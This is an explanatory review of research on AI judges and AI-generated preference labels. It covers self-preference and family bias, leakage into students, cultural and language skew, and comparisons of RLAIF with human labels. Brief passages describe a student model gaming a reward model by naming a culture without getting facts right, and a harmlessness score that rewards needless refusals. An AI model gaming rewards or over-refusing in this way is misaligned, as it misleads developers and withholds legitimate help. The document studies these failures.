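One possible explanation is that judges favour answers that are more predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. In the same study, judges gave the tokens in a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. After controls for quality, style and length, the odds of a judge supporting an answer were about 35% higher if a related model wrote it. When the researchers also controlled for predictability, the figure fell to about 12%, a drop of 61% on the log-odds scale.

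Familiarity therefore accounts for much of the effect statistically, but it may not be the cause. Something else that related models share, such as a way of organising answers, could make an answer both more predictable and more likely to be preferred by the judge. The researchers also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

Chen and colleagues came closer to a causal test by having another model rewrite both answers in the same style. In a comparison of two Llama models without chat training, the smaller model's measured self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the larger one's from 3.3 to 1.4. A shared style seems to remove part of the bias, although rewriting by a stronger model may also have narrowed the gap in quality between the answers.

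If familiarity is the cause, the bias could affect a student even when the student writes both answers. The teacher would tend to pick the answer closer to its own style, and training would move the student toward that style.

### Are more capable judges fairer?

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compares scores that trained annotators and nine models gave to 5,364 answers written by the same nine models. It fits a regression in which a judge's score depends on the human score, the judge's general leniency, whether the judge wrote the answer, and whether a related model wrote it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from related models, while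 Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

The biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale up to 1, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Noise in the human scores may have inflated the estimates for strong models, because a model that scores its own answers highly for their quality can then appear to favour itself. That can't easily explain the bias of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much weaker than GPT-4o.

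Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. The measure of self-preference is

share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for an arbitrary answer when the judge compares two other models

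LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest result, at 74% − 43%, or about +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 19% − 42%, or −23 points. Thirteen of the models were good at spotting the better of two clearly unequal answers, but ten of these were still biased by more than 8 points, six in favour of their own answers and four against them. The other three were close to neutral.

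The negative results need some caution because the measure doesn't compare judges on the same pairs. If other judges would also have rejected Claude's answers in these pairs, perhaps because GPT-5 and Gemini had overrated them, the −23 isn't good evidence that Claude is biased against itself.

Chen and colleagues found that larger models were fairer, but much of the trend may arise because tiny models can't judge. Measured self-preference was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answers half the time. If those answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, the judge appears to have a bias of 42 points even though it doesn't favour itself.

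Newer models still show the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models from four families answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias. It gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest, so its bias was only 0.97 places. In three of the four families, the more capable of the two models had the larger bias.

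The study also reports that judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than unrelated judges did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. Combining it with the 1.22 figure shows that a model placed its own answers about 1.4 places higher, and its relative's about 1.2 places higher, than unrelated judges did. Replacing a judge that wrote the answers with another model from the same family would therefore remove little of the bias.

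Showing the judges which model had written each answer made the bias slightly smaller, so the judges seem to respond to the text rather than the model's name. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know whether the related or the unrelated judges were closer to expert opinion.

The bias doesn't appear in every kind of judgement. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Each slightly favoured its own family on task accuracy, but not on the quality of the descriptions. A developer therefore can't assume that a bias measured on one task will have the same size or direction on another.

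### Does a judge favour students trained on its answers?

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of each of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers, so the three copies of each model differed only in whose answers they had learned from. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the smaller models' answers on two public benchmarks.

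On one benchmark, GPT-4o preferred the GPT-trained Mistral student to the Gemini-trained one 55.1% of the time, while Gemini did so only 36.8% of the time. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% higher, in relative terms, than the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini preferred the Gemini-trained student 63.2% of the time, compared with 44.9% for GPT-4o, which puts Gemini's figure 16.9% above their average. The preference leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. It measures how much more each judge favours its own student than the other judge does, but it can't show which judge is biased.

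| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These scores are averages over both benchmarks. The effect was large whenever Gemini was one of the judges and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so training on a judge's answers doesn't always produce it. When related models from the same series replaced GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the Mistral score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With older related models, it was 2.8%.

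In the test most relevant to preference training, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between existing answers, then trained students on these labels with direct preference optimisation. The score was only 5.2%. Some increase is to be expected, since this training aims to produce answers that the teacher prefers. Students seem to pick up far more of a teacher's style by imitating its answers than by learning from its labels.

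The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small text classifier identified the student 82% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Warning a judge against favouritism didn't help.

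*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested for the same effect in newer models and didn't find it. The study trained two small students on answers written by Claude, then compared the scores they got from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Leakage should have raised the scores Claude gave relative to GPT's as the students trained on more of Claude's answers, but no measure showed this for both students. The smallest training set had 1,000 examples, so the test would miss any leakage that had reached its full effect by that point.

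### Choosing a teacher, or a panel of them

The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher from a different family than the student and the models that wrote its training answers. The judge for the final test should come from a different family than the teacher. A developer can also have the teacher and several unrelated judges compare the same pairs of answers, to see whether the teacher favours related models more than the others do. People can then label the pairs on which the judges disagree. A shared base model may also give related models similar values, and a student may exploit a related reward model more easily. Comparing finished answers won't reveal either problem.

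*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a teacher's rate of agreement with human labels can hide preferences peculiar to one judge, so it can't replace these checks.

Combining several teachers reduces only the errors they don't share. If judges from four families each give answers from their own family six extra points, a Qwen student gets six extra points from the Qwen judge, which adds 1.5 points to the panel's average. But if all four judges add six points for formal writing, the average rises by the full six points.

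Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, nine judges from seven families had an average correlation of 0.44, so the panel was worth 9/4.52, or about two votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.44, or 2.3 votes. The panel's majority was right on 92.7% of pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%, though a developer needs reliable labels to find out which judge is best.

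Using judges from different model families didn't solve the problem. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any two judges, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two GPT models. This fits the earlier finding that judges from different companies agree with one another more often than they agree with people.

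A second judge from another family can still catch some of the first one's mistakes. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that a Qwen model checking another Qwen judge's verdicts recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to bias, and that the best checker from another family depended on the bias. Developers therefore have to test candidate checkers on the errors they need to catch.

People's errors overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth about four to six independent votes, so a few human labels may add more to a panel than another model would.

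## Whose culture do an AI teacher's preferences reflect?

An AI teacher can agree with people on most pairs of answers and still match one country's preferences whenever two countries disagree, and a single agreement rate won't show this. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 human labels, 600 from country A and 400 from country B. The AI teacher matches 510 of the labels from A (85%) and 240 of the labels from B (60%), so its overall agreement is 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. At the same rates for each country, its overall agreement would have been 82.5% with 900 labels from A and 100 from B, or 62.5% with 100 from A and 900 from B.

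Measuring cultural skew therefore means comparing the judge with each group separately and checking how well people within each group agree, since that agreement limits how well any judge can match them. *CuBEs* (2026), which tests model behaviour in 12 cultures, does both. It checks its AI judges against at least five annotators recruited from each culture and reports agreement within each culture.

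### Do judges side with American or Chinese raters?

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI judges with two groups of people. Three judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, came from American developers, and three came from Chinese developers. They rated 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American subjects and half with Chinese ones. For each image, they answered a question of taste or judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers to such questions can differ by culture. For example, convenience-store food suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in mainland China.

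Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators answered the same questions. Annotators within each group agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12, so one group's rating of an image was almost no help in predicting the other's.

| Judges' average error, in points | Against American raters | Against Chinese raters |
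|---|---|---|
| All images | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| American images | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese images | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The judges' ratings were closer to the Chinese raters' overall, but much of this is because the judges scored generously. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of a judge's ratings were a 1 or a 2. The American raters gave many of the Chinese images scores that low, and a judge that rarely goes below 3 won't match those scores, whatever its cultural leaning. The researchers chose questions that would split the two groups, and the Chinese raters were more lenient on most of the disputed ones. The researchers warn that which group the judges lean toward depends on this choice of questions.

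Generosity matters less for preference labels, because adding a point to every score doesn't change how a judge ranks two answers. On average, the judges favored American images very slightly, rating them 0.16 points above Chinese ones, while the American raters rated them 2.20 points higher and the Chinese raters 0.85 points lower. Across individual images, though, all six judges' ratings followed the Chinese raters' more closely than the American raters'.

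Instructions helped only a little. When the researchers told the judges to answer as an American, only Llama 4 Scout ended up closer to the American raters on Chinese images. Showing the judges five rated examples first strengthened their lean towards the Chinese raters, whichever group had rated the examples. A judge's country of origin shifted the difference between the two errors by only about 0.1 points, so a developer can't correct a skew just by picking a judge from the right country. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found much lower agreement between AI judges on cultural sensitivity than on more clear-cut criteria.

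The study had only ten annotators, and all of them knew both cultures well, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. It also used scores for images instead of choices between texts. A check with 30 pairs of real photographs found a weaker version of the same pattern.

### What happens in other languages?

A reward model can also serve a culture poorly because it lacks knowledge of it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that covers ten cultures, each in its own language. For each question, the reward model scores four answers and must give the correct one the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, had the best average, at 76.5%. Reward models did well on safety and worst on questions about values.

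Qwen3 scored 71.5% in English and 79.8% in Thai on CARB, so the benchmark doesn't show a simple advantage for English. But the questions differ between cultures, and some sets may be harder than others. CARB also doesn't measure agreement with people from each culture, because language models wrote the right answers from reference texts about that culture and the wrong ones from texts that didn't match it. Three annotators then checked a sample of 200 questions for each culture.

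CARB scores do seem to predict what a student learns. The researchers trained one student with each of 17 reward models and tested all the students on cultural tasks. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the students' results, while scores on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10%. (GPT-4o graded two of the three tests, so its own skew may have affected the results.)

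In another experiment, the researchers kept the prompt fixed, translated the answers into ten languages and had reward models score each version. The same content should get the same score in every language, but no model managed this. The strongest conventional model was fairly consistent when the prompt was in Chinese, while the next two favoured English.

The researchers also edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. The weaker reward models' scores changed more when the researchers switched the language, reworded the answer or removed the culture's name than when they changed the cultural fact itself. A student trained on these scores could raise them by naming the culture more often, even if it got nothing about the culture right.

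Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven judges a right and a wrong answer to exam questions in 15 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than guessing. The gap between languages was wider in the humanities and social sciences than in maths and engineering.

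The researchers also paired an English answer with one in another language. They measured each judge's lean as its accuracy when the right answer was in English minus its accuracy when it was in the other language. A judge that scored 90% and 70% would lean towards English by 20 points. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still nearly always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus nearly always leaned towards that language. As with family preference, judges tended to favour familiar text, but the lean remained when they found both answers equally predictable.

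In preference training, both answers are usually in the user's language, so differences in the teacher's accuracy between languages probably matter more than its lean towards English. A teacher that picks the right answer 85% of the time teaches a reward gap of 1.73 between right and wrong answers, and one that is right 55% of the time teaches a gap of only 0.20. A student would then get a much weaker push towards correct answers in Yoruba than in English, even if the teacher had no preference between cultures.

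Zhou and colleagues measured correctness rather than agreement with people's preferences, but a comparison with human annotators found a similar result. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three judges usually agreed with the annotators more than 85% of the time on whether a model had complied with a request or refused, but agreed notably less often in Igbo. Judges' verdicts are also inconsistent across languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites an earlier test of five judges in 25 languages, where this consistency averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels.

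### Do models give Western advice?

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist the advice was, from 1 to 5. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the score for the user's country, taken from the World Values Survey. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, while the advice for Japan was 0.43 points less individualist than the country's score.

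The paper cautions that it measures how models behave, not what users in these countries want. Someone in Nigeria who asks a chatbot about an unwanted marriage may not want the advice that the average survey answer implies.

The size of the gap is also doubtful. On attitudes to divorce, Nigeria scores exactly 1 and Japan exactly 5, which the paper describes as the two ends of the survey's answer scale. A national average could reach the end of the scale only if everyone gave the same extreme answer, so the calculation probably exaggerated some of the differences between countries.

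*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also found a Western lean in models' answers to survey questions. But Qwen models, which were developed in China, had the same lean, and a model built for Arabic didn't move towards Arab values. The paper attributes the result less to the training data than to the test of ten questions in English. Neither study looked at how models label preferences, so both are weak evidence about what an AI teacher would reward.

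### Would more human labels remove the skew?

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, and it can keep some of that model's values no matter who supplies the labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

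They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same labels and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first but levelled off about a third of the way through. Across runs of different sizes, reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve part of the original model, which may be why the difference persisted.

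A likely reason is that most labels have little to do with these values. A person's choice between two explanations of a spreadsheet formula has no bearing on whether freedom should rank above love, so the reward model keeps the ranking it started with. Replacing an AI teacher with human raters may therefore leave some of the skew in place, especially since many collections of human labels are smaller than 100,000 pairs. Labels directly about these values might reduce the skew faster, but the study didn't test this.

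The results concern one-word answers and two broad kinds of value. The gap between Llama and Gemma means that two developers with the same labels can end up with different values in their reward models. It isn't a gap between national cultures, since both models come from American companies.

Combining several reward models may not make their preferences much more representative. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with the opinions of different demographic groups. Some models matched people's opinions more closely than others, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was much the same for every model.

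### Whose preferences do human labels record?

Human labels need the same check, but it isn't possible for some datasets. For example, the public HH-RLHF data doesn't record which rater gave which label, so researchers can't separate the labels by group.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
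| Raters in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in the US and UK | 2,215, in five countries |

These figures come from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) ranked 21 models by the scores of English-speaking raters, who were more often white, Western and educated than the world's population. The order depended on where the raters came from. Mistral 7B rose seven places among raters in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven places among those in Asia. Some of this may be chance, since rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy.

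People within a country also disagreed widely. The most popular model for the American sample would be a rater's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. A group of 100 white Americans tended to choose a model that, on average, suited the whole American sample better than the model chosen by 100 representative Americans. But the white group's choice left non-white people worse off, which the overall average didn't show.

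For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, most of them written to express different values. The contrasts included traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression. For example, one grieving person may want comfort that draws on faith, while another may not. In all five countries, people's preferences centred on balanced answers but spread widely in every direction. A national majority can therefore be a poor guide to what a particular person there wants.

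The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

This narrow range also limits human labels, because raters can choose only from the answers they see. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one that stressed security 30% of the time. Even a perfectly representative group of raters couldn't have chosen those values on the other prompts. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

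In a training experiment, GPT-4o labelled whichever answer better fitted a chosen value. Student models fine-tuned on ordinary sets of answers expressed that value better than their starting models only about half the time. Those fine-tuned on more diverse sets did so about 70% to 90% of the time. A different labeller would not have made the ordinary sets more diverse.

### Can each country have its own reward model?

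Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, adapted a general reward model to each of seven countries with that country's labels from PRISM. Their method has two steps:

1. **Filtering.** Keep only the pairs where the general model gives the answer that local people chose less than a 50% chance of being preferred. The remaining labels are the ones that differ from the general view.
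2. **Weighting.** Give each remaining pair a smaller weight in training the more strongly the general model disagrees with it.

In the basic setting, the weight is

exp(general model's score for the chosen answer − its score for the rejected answer)

with a maximum of 1. If the general model scores the locally chosen answer 0.5 lower, the pair gets a weight of 0.61. If it scores that answer 3 lower, the weight is only 0.05. Training then uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss, multiplied by this weight. A tuned version raises the cut-off in the first step to 70%, so it also keeps pairs where the general model agrees only weakly.

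The table gives average accuracy on labels from people the models hadn't trained on.

| Reward model | All of a country's labels | Labels the general model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary training on the country's labels | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

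Filtering alone produced a model that performed worse than chance, because it learned from disagreements and lost much of what people share across cultures. The tuned version performed best overall, but it still matched the general model on about 71% of the disputed labels.

The table also shows roughly where the improvement came from. The general model gets about 41% of the labels wrong. The tuned version gains about 12 points by correcting some of these, but loses 7 points on labels that the general model had right. Ordinary training gains about 11 points and loses 8. More than half of the method's small advantage therefore comes from forgetting less, and the rest from learning more about the country.

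Mexico had the largest improvement over ordinary training, from 60.9% to 67.7% with the basic version, though the tuned version reached only 63.4%. With Tülu 3, a larger and more recent general model, the benefit almost disappeared. Weighting alone averaged 63.0%, against 62.9% for ordinary training, and adding the filter lowered it to 61.4%. All the training data was in English, including the labels from Chile and Mexico, so the results may not apply to people writing in Spanish.

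The weighting step that Oh and colleagues use also assumes that a label in strong conflict with the general model may be a mistake or an extreme view. This assumption is hard to check, though human labels are noisy enough to make it reasonable for many pairs. But if most people in a country firmly prefer an answer that the general model scores very low, the formula gives their labels almost no weight. Collecting several local labels for the same pair would help to distinguish a shared preference from careless mistakes, since taking the majority label should remove most of the mistakes and keep the preference, but PRISM has only one rater for each prompt.

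## Does training on AI labels give worse models by human judgement?

The direct test is to train one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then have people compare their answers. Lee and colleagues ran the first such comparison in 2023, and people liked the two models' answers about equally.

The experiment covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. The students were copies of the smallest PaLM 2 model, and the teacher was the largest. For each task, one reward model was trained on existing human labels and another on the teacher's labels for the same pairs. In the first two tasks, people ranked the answers from best to worst without ties. In the third, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe.

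| | Summaries | Helpful conversation | Harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-label student preferred to starting model | 71% | 63% | |
| Human-label student preferred to starting model | 73% | 64% | |
| AI-label student preferred to human-label student | 50% | 52% | |
| Harmless answers, AI-label student | | | 88% |
| Harmless answers, human-label student | | | 76% |
| Harmless answers, starting model | | | 64% |

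The small differences on summaries and helpfulness could be due to chance. The model trained on AI labels scored clearly higher on harmlessness, but this measure doesn't distinguish a tactful answer from a needless refusal, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

Length explains a lot of the improvement on summaries. Both trained students wrote summaries averaging just over 160 characters, while the starting model's averaged 132. When Lee and colleagues used a regression to estimate win rates at equal length, the AI-label student's win rate over the starting model fell from 71% to 59%, and the human-label student's fell from 73% to 61%. The correction hardly changed the results for helpful conversation. Neither student was clearly better than the other on either task.

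The tie is surprising because the AI-trained reward models were worse at predicting human choices. On helpfulness, they matched held-out human labels 67.8% of the time, against 76.0% for the human-trained models. The test favoured the human-trained models, since its labels came from the same collection as their training data. But in another comparison too, the more accurate reward model did not lead to a student that people preferred. Lee and colleagues tried two prompts for the teacher on summaries. One led to a reward model with 74.2% accuracy and the other to one with 77.9%, but people preferred the student trained with the less accurate model 59% of the time.

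### What can a tie hide?

Two students can tie because they write similar answers or because they fail on different prompts. If the AI-label student won 80% of comparisons on requests for advice and 20% on factual questions, with equal numbers of each, its overall win rate would be 50%. Rare failures are also hard to detect from a win rate. Giving dangerous advice once in 200 answers would lower a student's win rate by at most half a percentage point, while chance can move it by nearly four points in a sample of 700 comparisons.

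Lee and colleagues read the summaries and found that many were similar. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author. The model trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that wasn't in the post. These patterns may be due to chance, because a blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

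In one published example, someone bought a computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor elsewhere for about 2,000 kr, paying partly with a card the family shared. The summary by the model trained on human labels gave both prices correctly but left out the card. The summary by the model trained on AI labels mentioned the card but said the computer cost 7,000 kr. A person ranking these summaries has to decide whether a wrong price is worse than a missing detail, and the win rate doesn't show how they decided.

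Lee and colleagues also chose the final version of each student partly by how often a language model judged its summaries better than the starting model's. The student trained on human labels was therefore selected partly by AI judgement too, which may have made the two students more alike. The tie is also weak evidence about long chatbot answers, where biases toward headings, padding and flattery matter more than in a two-sentence summary, which has little room for them.

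### Are there newer comparisons?

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 asked people to compare models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels. In their 2026 review of the field, Liu and colleagues still relied on the 2023 experiment for the finding that AI labels can match human ones.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) includes a small human evaluation on HH-RLHF. The AI labels came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. With IPO, a relative of direct preference optimisation, people preferred the student trained on these labels to one trained on 50,000 original human labels 76.2% of the time, but to one trained on random labels only 52.6% of the time. Random labels did nearly as well as the probe's, so the student trained on human labels must have been unusually bad, and the 76.2%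 is weak evidence about AI labels. With ordinary direct preference optimisation, the student trained on human labels came out ahead.

Other recent studies lack either a model trained on human labels or human judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had human judges but no model trained on human labels. The majority of three annotators preferred its trained model to the starting model on 50.7% of 150 examples, called 40.7% ties and preferred the starting model on 8.7%. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of image generators, included a model trained entirely on human labels. A model trained on 25% human and 75% synthetic labels, with a correction for bias, roughly matched it. Without the correction, the same mixture did worse. But these results came from automatic scores and an AI judge, so they can't show whether people would agree.

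Lee and colleagues also tried mixing AI and human labels for summaries. People preferred the resulting model to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Would copying the teacher's answers work as well?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the apparent benefit of AI labels comes from using a stronger model for the labels than for the example answers. Developers at the time often trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it further on labels from GPT-4. The second step helped, but it also introduced a stronger model, which could have written the example answers too.

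The researchers tested several open models on the same set of prompts. One version of each model imitated GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's labels on the rest. This usually beat imitating GPT-3.5 on every prompt, sometimes by more than ten points. But a version that imitated GPT-4's answers on every prompt did as well or better. When the models started by imitating GPT-4, adding its labels improved them little or not at all. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

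The study tested the models on AlpacaEval, using the model that had supplied the labels as the judge, with the same prompt. That should have favoured the models trained on its labels, which makes the success of imitation more impressive. But no people took part, so the study measures what GPT-4 and Claude prefer.

Preference training can only raise the probability of answers that the student already gives. Suppose a student gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 tries, and its reward is 0.5 higher than that of every other answer. At β = 0.1, optimal training multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(5), or 148, so the student still gives it only about 1.5% of the time. If a stronger model gives that answer 30% of the time, a student that imitates it perfectly will too. Sharma and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 100 possible answers, where imitating the stronger model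 worked better because the pairs written by the student contained too few good answers to learn from.

This objection does not undermine the tie between human and AI labels, because both students started from the same model. Lee and colleagues also found improvements without a stronger teacher. When a model of the student's size labeled the summaries, people preferred the student to its starting model 68% of the time. In helpful conversation, a student trained directly on scores from its starting model beat that model 66% of the time.

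Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human labels. People can often recognise a detailed, insightful answer that they wouldn't have the time or knowledge to write, so their choices between answers may be more useful for training than the answers they write. Imitating a strong model also has a drawback, since student models seem to absorb more of its style from its answers than from its labels.

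### How can a model improve by judging itself?

A model that learns from its own judgements receives no new information about the world. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) suggests that a model learns more about human values during its early training than it uses when it writes. Labelling responses against a constitution draws on that knowledge directly, and training on the labels teaches the model to use it when writing.

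Young's theory starts from h, the list of numbers with which a model internally represents a prompt and answer. It assumes that three quantities are weighted sums of these numbers, written here as dot products:

- **The true safety of the answer:** h · v* + noise
- **The log-probability that the starting model gives it:** h · w + a constant for the prompt
- **The reward implied by the teacher's labels:** h · v_c

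Each set of weights is a direction. Answers further along v* are safer, those further along w are more likely, and those further along v_c please the teacher more. Putting these assumptions into the formula for the optimal student gives

w_new = w + v_c / β

Training therefore adds some of the teacher's direction to the student's. For a small change, average safety rises by about

(1/β) × v* · Σv_c

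where Σ is the covariance matrix of h, which records how the numbers vary together across the starting model's answers. If they all vary equally and independently, safety improves whenever v* · v_c is positive. The teacher can be quite wrong, as long as its direction points at least slightly toward safety.

Young gives an example in which each direction has only two numbers. The first represents safety, so v* is (1, 0). The table uses β = 1, and its last column shows, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely each direction points toward safety.

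| | Direction | Closeness to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.10 |
| Good teacher | (0.95, 0.31) | 0.95 |
| Student of the good teacher | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.63 |
| Bad teacher | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.80 |
| Student of the bad teacher | (−0.7, 1.595) | −0.40 |

The good teacher makes the student much safer, but it also raises the weight on the second number from 0.995 to 1.305. If that number measured formality, the student would also become more formal. A teacher can be bad even if its constitution isn't openly malicious. Young suggests that principles such as being authentic or "not being preachy" could point away from safety without anyone noticing.

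An appendix drops the assumption that safety is a weighted sum. Without it, training helps, at least at first, if the teacher's scores and true safety are positively correlated across the starting model's answers. A developer could estimate the correlation by having people rate a sample of those answers and comparing the ratings with the teacher's scores.

The theory also sets a ceiling. Let ρ be the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the model represents. Someone who always picked the safer of two random answers would get answers 0.56 standard deviations safer than average. A teacher limited to its own representation gets only ρ times that improvement, so the shortfall is at least

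(1 − ρ) × 0.56 standard deviations

At ρ = 0.8, the shortfall is 0.11 standard deviations. More labels from the same teacher won't reduce it, though a teacher that represents human values better might. Young proves this result for a single choice between two answers and says standard arguments extend it to a trained student.

Young cites the effect of the labelling model's size in Lee and colleagues' experiment as support. Labels from the largest PaLM 2 model matched people's choices 78.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the smallest. But the models trained on these labels differed much less, beating the starting model in 71% and 68% of comparisons respectively, a gap that could be chance. The smallest labelling model had a strong position bias, but averaging its judgements over both orders of the responses turned much of that bias into noise, which does less damage.

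Young offers a theory and reports no new experiments. The theory depends most on the assumption that a constitution makes the teacher judge by something close to v*. To explain why a model judges better than it writes, Young assumes that this match is nearly perfect, which is much of what needs explaining. The theory also assumes that everyone shares one v*, although people disagree about values. A teacher can't draw out values that its training text barely covered, such as the norms of some cultures, so Young recommends human labels for those.

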